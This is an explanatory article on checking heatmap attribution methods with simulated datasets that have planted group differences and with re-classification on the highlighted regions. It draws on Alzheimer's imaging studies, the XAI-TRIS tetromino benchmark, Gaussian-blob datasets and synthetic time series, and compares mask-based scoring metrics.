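# Testing explanation methods on simulated data with known group differences, and by re-classification on the highlighted regions

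## What problem do the two checks solve?

Attribution methods score each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a gene in a genetic profile or a time point in a recording, by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. The scores form a heatmap over the input. Scientists use heatmaps to learn what a model relies on and, in medicine, to look for signs of disease that nobody has described yet. With real data, however, researchers have no record of what the model relied on, so they can't check the heatmap directly. One alternative check is to build a dataset with known differences between the groups and see whether the heatmap marks them. The other is to give a classifier only the highlighted regions and see whether it can still tell the groups apart. Researchers use both checks in brain imaging, where the problem is easy to see.

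### A heatmap of the hippocampus

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a neural network to separate MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. They had 969 scans of 344 people, all from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public collection. The network is a classifier, which means it takes an input and returns a score for each group. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until the scores fit the known diagnoses, but nobody specifies which parts of the brain the network should use.

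A network can fit its training scans by memorising them, so the team held back 172 scans of 60 people who did not appear in training and tested the network on those. They used another 100 scans to choose settings and decide when to stop training. On the test scans, the network was correct 87.96% of the time.

That figure shows that the scans contain information associated with the diagnosis and that the network picks it up, but it doesn't show what that information is. To find out, the team used an attribution method, which scored every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) by its contribution to the Alzheimer's result. Much of the importance was in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which is involved in memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

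The heatmap marks the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease damages, but this doesn't prove that the heatmap is right, because nobody has established that this network used the hippocampus. The disease also enlarges the fluid-filled ventricles and thins the cortex, and groups of scans can differ for reasons unrelated to disease. Any of these differences could produce a high accuracy. Böhle and colleagues list the "lack of a ground truth" among the limits of their study and offer prior knowledge as a substitute, arguing that it seems reasonable to find relevance in the hippocampus because the disease strongly affects it. That is reasonable, but anyone in the field would have hoped for this result before the training began.

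People can't always tell from a network's accuracy which features it relies on. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained the same network design on eight versions of 1,980 ADNI scans. In half of the versions, software had removed everything outside the brain, a routine step called skull-stripping. In some versions, the team also reduced the scans to pure black and white, which erased the contrast between grey and white matter and left mainly shape. Mean accuracy was 81.6% on both the ordinary skull-stripped scans and one of the black-and-white versions, but 71.1% on scans with the skull and grey tones intact. The heatmaps concentrated at the boundary of the tissue, and Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the brain outline that skull-stripping creates. Calling that outline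 an artefact may be a little strong, since a shrunken brain has a different contour and the outline therefore carries some information about the disease.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which a classifier recognised Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent stretches of speech recordings, presumably because recording conditions differed between the groups. If a heatmap of the full recordings had highlighted hesitations and missing words, it would have been plausible that the classifier relied on them, and there would have been no way to tell whether it did.

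### Where the scores come from

A heatmap is the product of a second procedure, which someone applies to the finished network and which can go wrong even when the network is sound. Six attribution methods come up repeatedly in this literature:

- Gradients measure how much the class score S would change if the value of voxel i changed very slightly, which is the partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ.
- Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of a late layer in a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), weights them by the gradients of the class score, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the input, which makes for a coarse heatmap.
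- Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many steps between a blank baseline image and the real one, then multiplies each voxel's average by the difference between its real and its baseline value.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until it reaches the voxels.
- LIME switches off random patches of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, whose coefficients become the scores of the patches.
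- SHAP applies the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, so that a feature's score is its average contribution across the possible combinations of other features.

Explanation methods that measure different quantities can produce different heatmaps for the same network. Böhle and colleagues compared LRP with guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. LRP gave patients much higher scores than healthy people, while guided backpropagation gave the two groups similar heatmaps. Among correctly classified patients, the LRP score of the hippocampus rose as the hippocampus got smaller (a correlation of −0.56 with its volume), but the guided backpropagation score showed no such relation (0.10). They interpret this to mean that LRP shows what supports the diagnosis in a given patient, while guided backpropagation shows where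 a change would most affect the output. That may be right, but a reader who saw only one of the two heatmaps would not know which of these it showed.

Worse, a heatmap may look convincing but have little to do with the network. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which guided backpropagation, and a version of Grad-CAM that builds on it, still produced convincing heatmaps after researchers had randomised the network's weights or the labels in its training data. A network with random weights contains no information about Alzheimer's disease, but a heatmap that follows the visible anatomy will still tend to highlight named structures, some of which will appear in the literature on the disease.

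### How researchers have validated heatmaps

*Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 92 studies, published up to 1 March 2022, that used machine learning to predict dementia and explained the predictions. In 41 of the 58 imaging studies, researchers judged the explanations by comparing the highlighted regions with earlier findings about the anatomy of dementia. In seven of the 92 studies, researchers designed statistical tests, for example of whether a region's importance correlated with its volume or with cognitive decline. In nine, they applied more than one attribution method and could see whether the results agreed. Clinicians did not systematically validate the explanations in any of the 92 studies.

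Other reviews report similar findings, but they cover overlapping studies and count them in different ways, so they should not be read as showing a trend. Of the 75 neuroimaging studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 26 did not validate their explanations, 31 did so only qualitatively, and 18 made some quantitative comparison. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, covered about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025 and still found no reliable way to validate explanations. They describe the usual reliance on intuition and previous findings as prone to bias. Cancer researchers more often have doctors judge the explanations than compare them with the literature. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reports that 104 of 193 studies relied mainly on expert feedback. Only ten used quantitative measures, and most of those measures assessed the model's predictions,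 not the explanations.

Comparing a heatmap with earlier findings can reveal obvious errors, such as highlighting in the corner of the image, outside the head, but it can miss less obvious ones. Suppose a network relies on the outline of the brain, and a faulty attribution method marks the hippocampus instead. Because the heatmap matches the literature, a researcher would accept it and miss both the method's error and the network's weakness.

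When a heatmap marks a region that no earlier study has linked to the disease, the attribution method may have failed, the network may have relied on an artefact, or the network may have found a real sign of disease that nobody knew about. Earlier studies cannot show which of these happened, so it is easiest to dismiss the region as noise. Martin and colleagues found that most studies could not assess the value of highlighted regions without known relevance to the disease, and they warn that reliance on earlier literature "can inhibit the discovery of new mechanistic insights". This is a problem because one reason Böhle and colleagues give for making heatmaps is the hope of finding new biomarkers.

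Researchers can also adjust their expectations to fit the heatmap they get. *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* (2026) presents heatmaps for four stages of Alzheimer's disease. In people without impairment the heatmap is diffuse, which the paper considers fitting because a healthy brain has no damage to concentrate on. It even concludes that the pattern "proves" the absence of artificial activations in clinically irrelevant regions. In people with mild impairment the heatmap concentrates on the hippocampus and its surroundings, which also fits expectations. It is hard to think of a heatmap for the healthy group that could not have been explained in a similar way. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), researchers who work on text admit to doing the same thing. They rated heatmaps as good when the marked words were the ones they would have marked themselves, and were disappointed when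 they were not. The paper calls this explanation confirmation bias.

The same preference can enter earlier, when researchers choose the method's settings. LRP has a parameter, β, that controls how far evidence against a diagnosis lowers the scores. Böhle and colleagues favoured values near zero, partly because the scores then tracked hippocampal volume more closely (the correlation was −0.56 at β = 0 and −0.36 at β = 1). That choice may well be right, but agreement with known anatomy is weaker evidence once known anatomy has helped to select the setting. Agreement between studies can also be weaker evidence than it appears. In the review by Martin and colleagues, the most common finding was that the hippocampus was among the most informative regions, reported by 43 of 76 studies, but 67 of the review's 92 studies used ADNI data.

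Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, made the comparison more rigorous. They combined 77 earlier analyses of brain tissue into a single map of where Alzheimer's disease causes damage, called it the ground truth, and measured how far it overlapped with heatmaps from a network trained on scans of 502 other people. Integrated gradients overlapped best, ahead of LRP and a version of Grad-CAM. Measuring the overlap is better than judging it by eye, but the map only records where patients differ from healthy people on average, one location at a time. It doesn't show which regions this network used. If the network needed only a few of the damaged regions, or none of them, a correct heatmap would overlap poorly with the map and score lower than a worse one.

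### The two checks

Researchers therefore need a standard that does not depend on what they already believe about the disease, and a study of genetic data shows how to make one. Orlenko and Moore (2021), in *A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association*, trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on genetic variants from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They ranked the variants with three importance scores: the one built into the random forest, SHAP, and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when the values of one feature are shuffled. All three scores ranked the same APOE variant, a well-known risk factor, first. They disagreed on the lower ranks, and the real data could not show which ranking was correct.

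The literature could not resolve the disagreement, so Orlenko and Moore also simulated datasets in which they knew the true order of the features and could count how often each method was right. In one setting, with 1,000 simulated people, half of them cases, and variants that acted in pairs, permutation importance identified the top feature in 91% of the datasets, SHAP in 82%, and the built-in score in 42%.

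In the first check, researchers construct data, or alter real data, so that they know which features differ between the groups. These are called planted features, and the ground-truth mask marks the positions that a correct heatmap should highlight. The check tests whether the attribution method highlights the planted features and no others. It assumes that the model has learned to use these features, which is a separate question.

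The second check, re-classification, uses real data. Researchers keep only the regions that the heatmap highlights, discard the rest of the input, and classify again, usually with a newly trained classifier. This tests whether the highlighted regions are enough by themselves to tell the groups apart. Unlike in a comparison with the literature, a region can pass this check even if no earlier study has reported it. Böhle and colleagues proposed the reverse check for future work, in which researchers remove the areas that seem important and train the classifier again.

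Neither check was common when Martin and colleagues made their count, with only six of 92 studies using one or both. Three studies, including one by Orlenko and Moore, used simulated data in which the researchers controlled the features that separate the groups. Four studies reused the identified regions, three as inputs for a second classification and one as anatomical landmarks. A study by Beebe-Wang and colleagues is counted in both groups.

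## How is a dataset built so that the difference between groups is known?

Researchers who simulate data choose how the groups differ before they train a classifier. They write a program that generates each example, adds a pattern according to the example's group, and records the pattern's position.

### The recipe

Most image datasets of this kind come from the same six steps.

1. Choose a background, such as random noise or a photograph. The choice must not depend on the group, or the background becomes a second difference.
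2. Draw a label. A simulated coin toss puts each example in one of two groups, so that a classifier that guesses is right about half the time.
3. Add a pattern that depends on the label, for example a T shape in one group and an L shape in the other.
4. Set the strength of the pattern relative to the background.
5. Record the ground-truth mask, with a 1 at every position it marks and a 0 everywhere else.
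6. Train a classifier and confirm, on new examples from the same program, that it can do the task. If it is only guessing, the heatmap has nothing to find.

Ordinary photographs can't replace the first three steps, even if someone outlines the object in each one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird, whose outline is not a safe ground truth because the classifier may also rely on the scenery behind it. That paper's dataset places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. As long as the scenes give no clue to the shape, a classifier that classifies the shape correctly must be using the shape itself.

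The sixth step is to check whether the model uses the planted pattern. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises many earlier designs because their ground truth comes only from how the data were generated, which may not match how the model behaves. High accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because if the planted pattern is the only difference between the groups, an accurate classifier must be using at least part of it, but not necessarily all.

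### What the strength setting does

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark of block shapes on noisy backgrounds, write the third and fourth steps as one formula:

x = αa + (1 − α)η

Here x is the finished image, a is the pattern (zero everywhere outside the shape), η is the background noise, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the pattern relative to the noise. Before mixing, the patterns and the noise are scaled to the same overall size across the dataset, measured by the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values. Without this scaling, the same α would give different relative strengths in different datasets.

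At α = 0 the images contain only noise, so the groups are identical and no classifier can beat 50% accuracy. At α = 1 there is no noise and the task is trivial. Between these values, the difficulty depends on the ratio of the pattern's weight to the noise's weight, α/(1 − α). For shapes in a fixed position, Clark and colleagues used α = 0.03, which gives the pattern about 3% of the weight of the noise.

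Each shape covers only 256 of the 4,096 pixels, so the scaling makes a pattern pixel four times as strong as a typical noise pixel. After weighting, a pattern pixel is about an eighth (0.124) of the noise's standard deviation, which is too weak to detect at a single pixel. But the groups differ at 512 pixels (the T's and the L's), and a classifier can add up the evidence from all of them. The group averages are then 0.124 × √512 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations apart, which limits accuracy to about 92%. The classifiers that Clark and colleagues trained reached 88% to 90%.

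Clark and colleagues chose α by trying 20 values and looking for the point where average test accuracy reached 80%. A much weaker pattern would leave the classifier with nothing to learn, and a much stronger one would be so conspicuous that even a poor attribution method might mark it. However, harder tasks need stronger patterns to reach the same accuracy. When the shapes moved around the image, α had to rise to 0.575, and the researchers concede that shapes this prominent are not very realistic. They mention the alternative of fixing α for all tasks and letting the accuracy vary. With either approach, the tasks being compared also differ in pattern strength or in accuracy.

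### A worked example with four blobs

In *Going Beyond Saliency Maps*, Liu, Adeli and colleagues (2021) introduced a new explanation method for brain scans. They first tested it on simulated data in which they had made the groups differ in brightness, so they knew what difference the method should find.

The simulated dataset has two groups of 512 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every image contains four Gaussian blobs, which are bright spots that fade smoothly from the centre. There is one blob in each quarter of the image, at a random position within that quarter. The groups differ in the magnitude of the two off-diagonal blobs (top right and bottom left), which is drawn from U(1,5) in the first group, where every value between 1 and 5 is equally likely, and from U(4,8) in the second. The magnitude of the other two blobs is drawn from U(1,6) in both groups. These two blobs represent individual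 variation, the differences between people's brains that exist whether or not anyone is ill. The added noise is very small (a standard deviation of 0.002), so the difficulty of telling the groups apart depends almost entirely on how far the two ranges for the off-diagonal blobs overlap.

Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 80% of the images, and it classified 87.5% of the remaining images correctly. For a task this simple, that may look disappointing, but no classifier could be expected to do better. A magnitude of 2 can only come from the first group and a magnitude of 7 only from the second, but a magnitude of 4.5 is equally likely in both. Each range is four units wide and the overlap is one unit, so a quarter of the images in each group fall in the overlap, where even a perfect classifier has to guess and is wrong half the time:

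highest accuracy = 1 − ½ × P(overlap) = 1 − ½ × ¼ = 87.5%

The exact match is partly luck, since chance can move the result by a couple of points with about 205 test images, but it is still good evidence that the network had learned nearly all there was to learn. The calculation assumes that both off-diagonal blobs in an image share one magnitude. If the program drew the two magnitudes separately, an image would be ambiguous only when both fell in the overlap. That would happen in one image in 16, and the ceiling would be 96.9%.

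A known ceiling can also reveal that a classifier is using something it shouldn't. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built an earlier version of the blob dataset, with the ranges U(1,4) and U(3,6), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*. They put the ceiling at 90%, but a third of each range overlaps with the other, so the formula gives 1 − ½ × ⅓ = 83.3%. Two later papers that reuse these ranges, *Metadata Normalization* (2021) and *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025), give 83.3%.

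In this version, the magnitude elsewhere in the image also differs between the groups. It represents a nuisance such as age, which a fair classifier should ignore. An ordinary network in *Metadata Normalization* reached 94.1% in training, well above the ceiling, so it must have used the nuisance. A classifier that uses both magnitudes can reach 1 − ½ × 1/9 = 94.4%, because only one image in nine has both in the overlap. A researcher who had planted the second difference by accident could have noticed it from the accuracy before making any heatmaps.

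### How the heatmaps compared with the true pattern

Liu and colleagues defined the true pattern as the difference in magnitude at the two off-diagonal blobs. They compared it with heatmaps from four existing methods: backpropagation (plain gradients), guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two.

The paper's own method trains further networks, called simulators, to explain the classifier. One simulator alters an image from the first group so that the classifier's raw output moves towards the second group by a set amount, and another does the reverse. Each must also be able to undo the other's changes, which discourages them from altering anything unrelated to the group. The heatmap is the original image minus the altered one.

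The five methods produce scores on different scales, so Liu and colleagues used normalised cross-correlation, which compares the shape of two maps regardless of scale. The simulator came closest to the true pattern. It brightened or dimmed the off-diagonal blobs without changing the other two. A simpler version with a separate encoder for each direction gave a less robust pattern.

The heatmaps from backpropagation, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM were noisy and repeatedly switched between positive and negative, although the planted difference has the same sign at every pixel. Grad-CAM was smooth but too blurred to locate the blobs, as expected given that the network's convolutional layers end in a grid of only 4 by 4 cells.

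The comparison favours the simulator to some extent, because its output is a difference in brightness, as is the true pattern. Gradients show the network's sensitivity to its input, and an accurate map of sensitivity need not look like a pair of smooth blobs. Liu and colleagues wanted a picture of the group difference, and the noisy heatmaps are poor ones, but they may still describe the network correctly. Also, if the two informative blobs share a magnitude, the network can tell the groups apart using only one of them, although the true pattern includes both.

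### What the design choices test

The task is easiest when the pattern stays in a fixed position. A linear classifier, which gives each pixel a weight and adds up the results, can then solve it, and researchers can average the heatmaps of many images to reduce noise. Brain scans that software has aligned to a common template are roughly like this, because the hippocampus is in about the same place in all of them. A lesion that can appear anywhere is more like a moving pattern. The classifier then has to recognise the pattern wherever it occurs, each image needs its own mask, and averaging the heatmaps produces a blur. Liu and colleagues let their blobs move within a quarter of the image. In one version of Clark and colleagues' data, the shapes move across the whole image and turn by multiples of 90 degrees. Pattern size also matters, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very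 small shapes to expose methods that produce only coarse heatmaps.

Researchers can also plant an interaction, in which two features distinguish the groups only in combination. In one of the designs by Clark and colleagues, every image contains a T and an L, and the program makes each shape bright by adding it to the background or dark by subtracting it. In the first group the two shapes have the same sign (both added or both subtracted), and in the second they have opposite signs. All four combinations are equally common, so each shape is bright in half of the images in each group and dark in the other half. As a result, no single pixel indicates the group, and a linear classifier can do no better than chance. Such data test whether an attribution method can identify features that matter only together, like the paired genetic variants that Orlenko and Moore simulated.

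A pattern can also change a pixel's variability without changing its average. Clark and colleagues do this by replacing the sum with a product, x = (1 − αa)η, so that the pattern reduces the noise inside the shape. The noise averages zero with or without the pattern, so there is again no difference in averages for a linear classifier to use.

Both the pattern and the background determine which pixels help the classifier. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, a pixel outside the shape is useless to the classifier. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. When Clark and colleagues blurred the noise to imitate this, pixels near the shape carried information about the noise inside it, which the classifier could then subtract. Such pixels are called suppressor variables. They help the model although they do not differ between the groups. With blurred noise,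 the classifiers were right at least 99.9% of the time at α = 0.02, a weaker setting than the one that gave 88% to 90% with independent noise. A benchmark with only independent noise would not test how an attribution method treats suppressor variables.

### When the evidence is a missing pattern

*Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) uses a simulated dataset in which one group has a feature that the other lacks, as in many medical problems. The dataset follows a 2018 recipe by Baumgartner and colleagues and has 10,000 images of blurred noise, half of them "healthy" and half "patients". Each patient image also has a circle, near the top left for one disease or near the bottom right for the other. Both diseases have the same label.

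A healthy image has no circle, and a classifier can recognise it only because both places where a circle might be are empty. If the mask records only what the program has drawn, it is blank for every healthy image, and a heatmap that correctly marks the two empty places is scored as wrong at every pixel it marks. To score that heatmap fairly, the mask has to include both places. In a patient image with a circle at the top left, the circle is enough to show illness, and the empty place at the bottom right adds no evidence of it.

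Clark and colleagues faced the same problem with their fixed shapes, where one group has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. An image without a T must belong to the second group, even if the L is hidden, so their mask covers both places in every image. When the shapes move, the missing shape has no set location, so the mask covers only the shape that is present. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem because all their images have four blobs and only the brightness varies.

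Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, built two datasets that make the problem harder. In Disc-A, each image shows a number of triangles, and the label is whether that number is odd or even. Removing any triangle or adding one in any gap changes the label, so the gaps are as informative as the triangles. In Disc-B, each image contains exactly two of three kinds of shape (discs, triangles and squares). The label is the missing kind, which could have appeared almost anywhere in the image.

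Triangles and squares together in Disc-B imply that there are no discs, so one might mark both. But a single mask cannot show which shapes are informative, because that depends on the comparison. Compared with images without squares, which contain discs and triangles, the squares in a disc-free image are informative and the triangles are not. Compared with images without triangles, the reverse is true.

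Eckstein and colleagues trained a cycle-GAN, a set of networks that translate images from one group into another, to turn each image into a similar one that the classifier assigns to a different group. They then used this counterpart, instead of a blank image, as the baseline that the attribution methods compare the original with. With integrated gradients, an empty spot on a blank background scores exactly zero against a blank baseline because the two are identical there, even if the classifier relies on the spot being empty. If the counterpart has a disc there, the spot can receive a nonzero score.

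Eckstein and colleagues had no usable mask, so they scored the heatmaps by copying the highlighted region from the original image into its counterpart and measuring how far the classifier's output moved back towards the original group. They repeated this with increasingly large regions and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1, which is high when a small region is enough to move the output back.

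| Heatmap | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, counterpart as baseline | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM, single image | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM, image and counterpart | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pixel difference between image and counterpart | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random scores | 0.54 | 0.48 |

On Disc-B, where the label is a missing shape, integrated gradients did no better than random scores with a blank baseline, but far better with the counterpart image as the baseline. Subtracting one image from the other, without using the classifier, did equally well. Most of the improvement on these two datasets therefore seems to come from the pairs of images, since the cycle-GAN had already isolated what differs. On real microscope images of synapses, the attribution methods contributed more. The best of them scored 0.79 with the counterpart,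 against 0.63 for the pixel difference. All these scores exclude the images that the cycle-GAN failed to translate.

*What is Missing?* (2026) proposes a way to find such evidence without generating new images. Attribution methods usually explain the score of the group the classifier chose. Researchers can instead compute the heatmap for the "no discs" label on an image that contains discs. The discs should then receive negative scores, which suggests that the label depends on their absence but doesn't prove it, because noise can also produce negative scores.

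### The same recipe for time series

In a time series, such as a heart trace or a sensor reading, the pattern occupies a stretch of time instead of an area. Researchers have usually written their own programs to generate such data. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers a Python package that does it for them, using an approach from an earlier study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* by Baer et al. (2025). Each series is a sum:

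x = n + f

The background n is present throughout the series, and the feature f is zero outside a chosen window. The package stores this window as the mask, with a 1 for every time point inside it.

This formula has no α, but it is the earlier one on a different scale. Dividing αa + (1 − α)η by (1 − α) gives the noise η plus the pattern a multiplied by α/(1 − α). If the pattern and noise both start at size 1, a feature with amplitude 3 on noise with standard deviation 1 corresponds to α = 0.75.

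Baer's worked example uses series of 100 time points. One group has a single smooth pulse, and the other has an oscillation that repeats every 10 points. Each feature lasts 30 points and starts at a random time. The package generates 200 series for training and 50 for testing, with a different random seed for each set.

A user can also fix the window or let it move, and can replace the independent noise with a random walk, in which each value depends on the one before. With several channels, such as the electrodes of a brain recording, the feature can appear in one channel or in several at the same moment.

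Baer warns that the generating program may introduce an unintended difference between the groups, such as in the overall statistics of the signal, which a classifier could use instead of the planted feature. An ordinary preparation step can also introduce one. Suppose researchers standardise each series separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A pulse raises the mean of its series, so the subtraction lowers the rest of the series. An oscillation over complete cycles averages to zero, so it does not shift the background. The background outside the window is therefore lower in the pulse group than in the oscillation group, and a classifier could separate the groups without using the window. Clark and colleagues divide every image in a dataset by the same number, which avoids this problem.

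## How is a heatmap scored against the known difference, and how well do methods do?

Researchers can use a ground-truth mask to measure how well a heatmap agrees with the planted difference. Several metrics are in use, and they can rank the same heatmaps differently because each counts some errors and ignores others.

### Four scores

To compute precision, a researcher takes the k highest-scoring pixels of the heatmap, where k is the number of pixels in the mask, and finds the fraction that lie inside the mask. This suits readers who look only at the most prominent regions. Precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how much higher the top pixels score than the rest. It also doesn't measure how far the wrong pixels are from the mask.

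Mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = Σ |sᵢ| over the mask / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. Importance outside the mask lowers the result by the same amount however far it is from the mask. Leaving out part of the mask does not lower the result, so a heatmap that marks only one planted pixel gets a perfect 1.

The earth mover's distance also reflects where the errors are. Researchers scale the heatmap and the mask so that each adds up to 1. They then treat the heatmap as a pile of earth and calculate the cheapest way to shovel it into the shape of the mask, where moving earth costs the amount times the distance. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues turn this cost into a score by comparing it with the largest distance between any two pixels:

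earth mover's score = 1 − lowest cost / largest distance

Importance just outside the mask barely lowers this score, but importance on the far side of the image lowers it a lot. Pixels that the heatmap missed also lower the score, because importance has to be moved to them from elsewhere.

Normalised cross-correlation, which Liu and colleagues used for their blobs, multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of each map:

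cross-correlation = Σ sᵢmᵢ / (√Σsᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

Here mᵢ is the true pattern at pixel i. Some versions first subtract each map's average. Without that step, the formula is the same as cosine similarity, the score used in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. The score falls when the heatmap marks wrong pixels, misses planted ones or weights them unevenly, but it doesn't depend on how far the wrong pixels are from the planted ones. It can also compare a heatmap with a graded pattern that has positive and negative parts. Because the score takes sign into account, heatmaps that kept switching sign did badly in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Clark and colleagues remove the signs before scoring, so under their method the switching would not have lowered those heatmaps' scores.

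### An example with ten pixels

Suppose an image is a strip of ten pixels and the planted features are pixels 3 and 4. Heatmaps A and B both put 0.6 of their importance on pixel 3, but A puts the other 0.4 on pixel 5 and B puts it on pixel 10.

The scaled mask has 0.5 on each planted pixel. To turn A into the mask, 0.1 must move from pixel 3 to pixel 4 and 0.4 from pixel 5 to pixel 4. Each move is one pixel long, so the amounts multiplied by their distances add up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. For B, the 0.4 must move six pixels, so the total is 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5. The largest distance on the strip is 9, so A scores 1 − 0.5/9 = 0.94 and B scores 1 − 2.5/9 = 0.72.

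The table adds two more heatmaps. C gives only pixel 3 a nonzero score, and D gives all ten pixels the same score. Where pixels tie, the precision is the average over random tie-breaks.

| Heatmap | Precision | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score | Cross-correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 on pixel 3, 0.4 on pixel 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| B: 0.6 on pixel 3, 0.4 on pixel 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
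| C: 1.0 on pixel 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| D: 0.1 on every pixel | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Only the earth mover's score separates A from B, which matters if pixel 5 is a slight blur and pixel 10 is a different part of the brain. But it can't separate A from C, although A puts 40% of its importance on a pixel that carries no information and C puts none there. It also gives D, which contains no information, nearly the same score as B, so a score of 0.7 may not be evidence that a heatmap is informative.

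Baer's time-series package includes mass accuracy and precision (which it calls relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy) and two area-under-the-curve scores. One of these, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen position inside the mask ranks above a randomly chosen position outside it, so it doesn't require a cut-off k. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* gives each feature a true degree of importance instead of a yes or no, so it uses scores that compare two distributions. One example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one distribution is used to approximate the other.

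The form of a heatmap can also affect its score. Some methods produce smooth patches and others produce speckle or outlines, and *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) measures these differences without a mask. Its measures include the share of importance on the boundary of the highlighted area and how disordered the importance values are within small patches. A researcher who knows that a method produces mostly outlines can ask whether a low score reflects the wrong location or only the wrong texture.

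### XAI-TRIS

The most thorough application of these scores to simple images is XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of T and L shapes described in the previous section. The shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from *Tetris*, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the 2024 journal version, Clark and colleagues combined four problems with three backgrounds to make twelve datasets of 40,000 images each.

The four problems are linear (shapes in a fixed place), multiplicative (shapes that change the strength of the noise), moving shapes, and XOR (two shapes whose signs match or differ). The three backgrounds are independent noise, correlated (blurred) noise, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

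The team trained three kinds of classifier: a linear model, which can solve only the linear problem; a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer; and a convolutional network. They trained five models for each combination of classifier and dataset. They then applied sixteen attribution methods, mostly with default settings, and scored the heatmaps of test images that every suitable classifier had labelled correctly. Leaving out misclassified images is sensible because a model that gets an image wrong may have relied on something other than the shape.

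No method came out best. Methods tended to score alike within a setting, especially among the gradient-based methods and among the SHAP variants, but every method's scores varied greatly between settings. The perceptron's heatmaps were usually noisier than the convolutional network's, even when both models were accurate. In many settings, all methods had a mass accuracy of 0.5 or lower, so at least half of the importance fell on pixels outside the mask.

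How a mass accuracy of 0.5 compares with chance depends on the size of the mask. In the linear problem, the mask contains both shapes and, with their softened edges, covers roughly a fifth of the image. A heatmap of random scores would therefore have a mass accuracy of about 0.2, so 0.5 is a modest improvement. In the problem with moving shapes, the shapes are smaller and only one is present, so the mask covers about 4% of the image and 0.5 would be more than ten times the chance level. The best results came from this problem. With the convolutional network, LRP averaged above 0.8 on independent noise and on photographs, and integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP also averaged above 0.8 on independent noise.

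PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to cope with correlated noise, did very well on the linear problem but mostly lost this advantage on the non-linear ones. LIME failed on every problem, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it may be unsuitable for images with this many pixels. Its simple linear model may not be able to separate the effects of 4,096 pixels.

### Why some of the tested methods ignore the model

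Clark and colleagues also scored four maps made without using the classifier. One contains random numbers, and another is the image itself with negative values set to zero. The other two come from the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, which respond where brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next.

The random map, which sets the practical baseline, had an average earth mover's score of about 0.7 for the moving shapes and 0.875 for the other problems. As in the strip example, its score is high because evenly spread importance is never very far from the mask, and is closer still when the mask has a shape near each of two opposite corners. This leaves only a narrow range above the baseline in which methods can meaningfully differ.

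The edge filters are harder to beat. On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the moving shapes and on the XOR problem. The program blurs the background over a width of 10 pixels and the shapes over only 1.5, so the outlines of the shapes are the only abrupt changes in the image. The mask in these problems covers every shape, so a filter that highlights the shapes also highlights the masked region.

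The edge filter's output doesn't explain the model, because it would be the same for a network with random weights or one that ignored the shapes and guessed. If the filter scores as high as an attribution method, the method's high score is weak evidence that it explains the model, since it could have copied the visible structure of the image without extracting anything from the model. The first section described heatmaps that stayed convincing after a network's weights were randomised, and comparing a method with an edge filter can expose the same fault.

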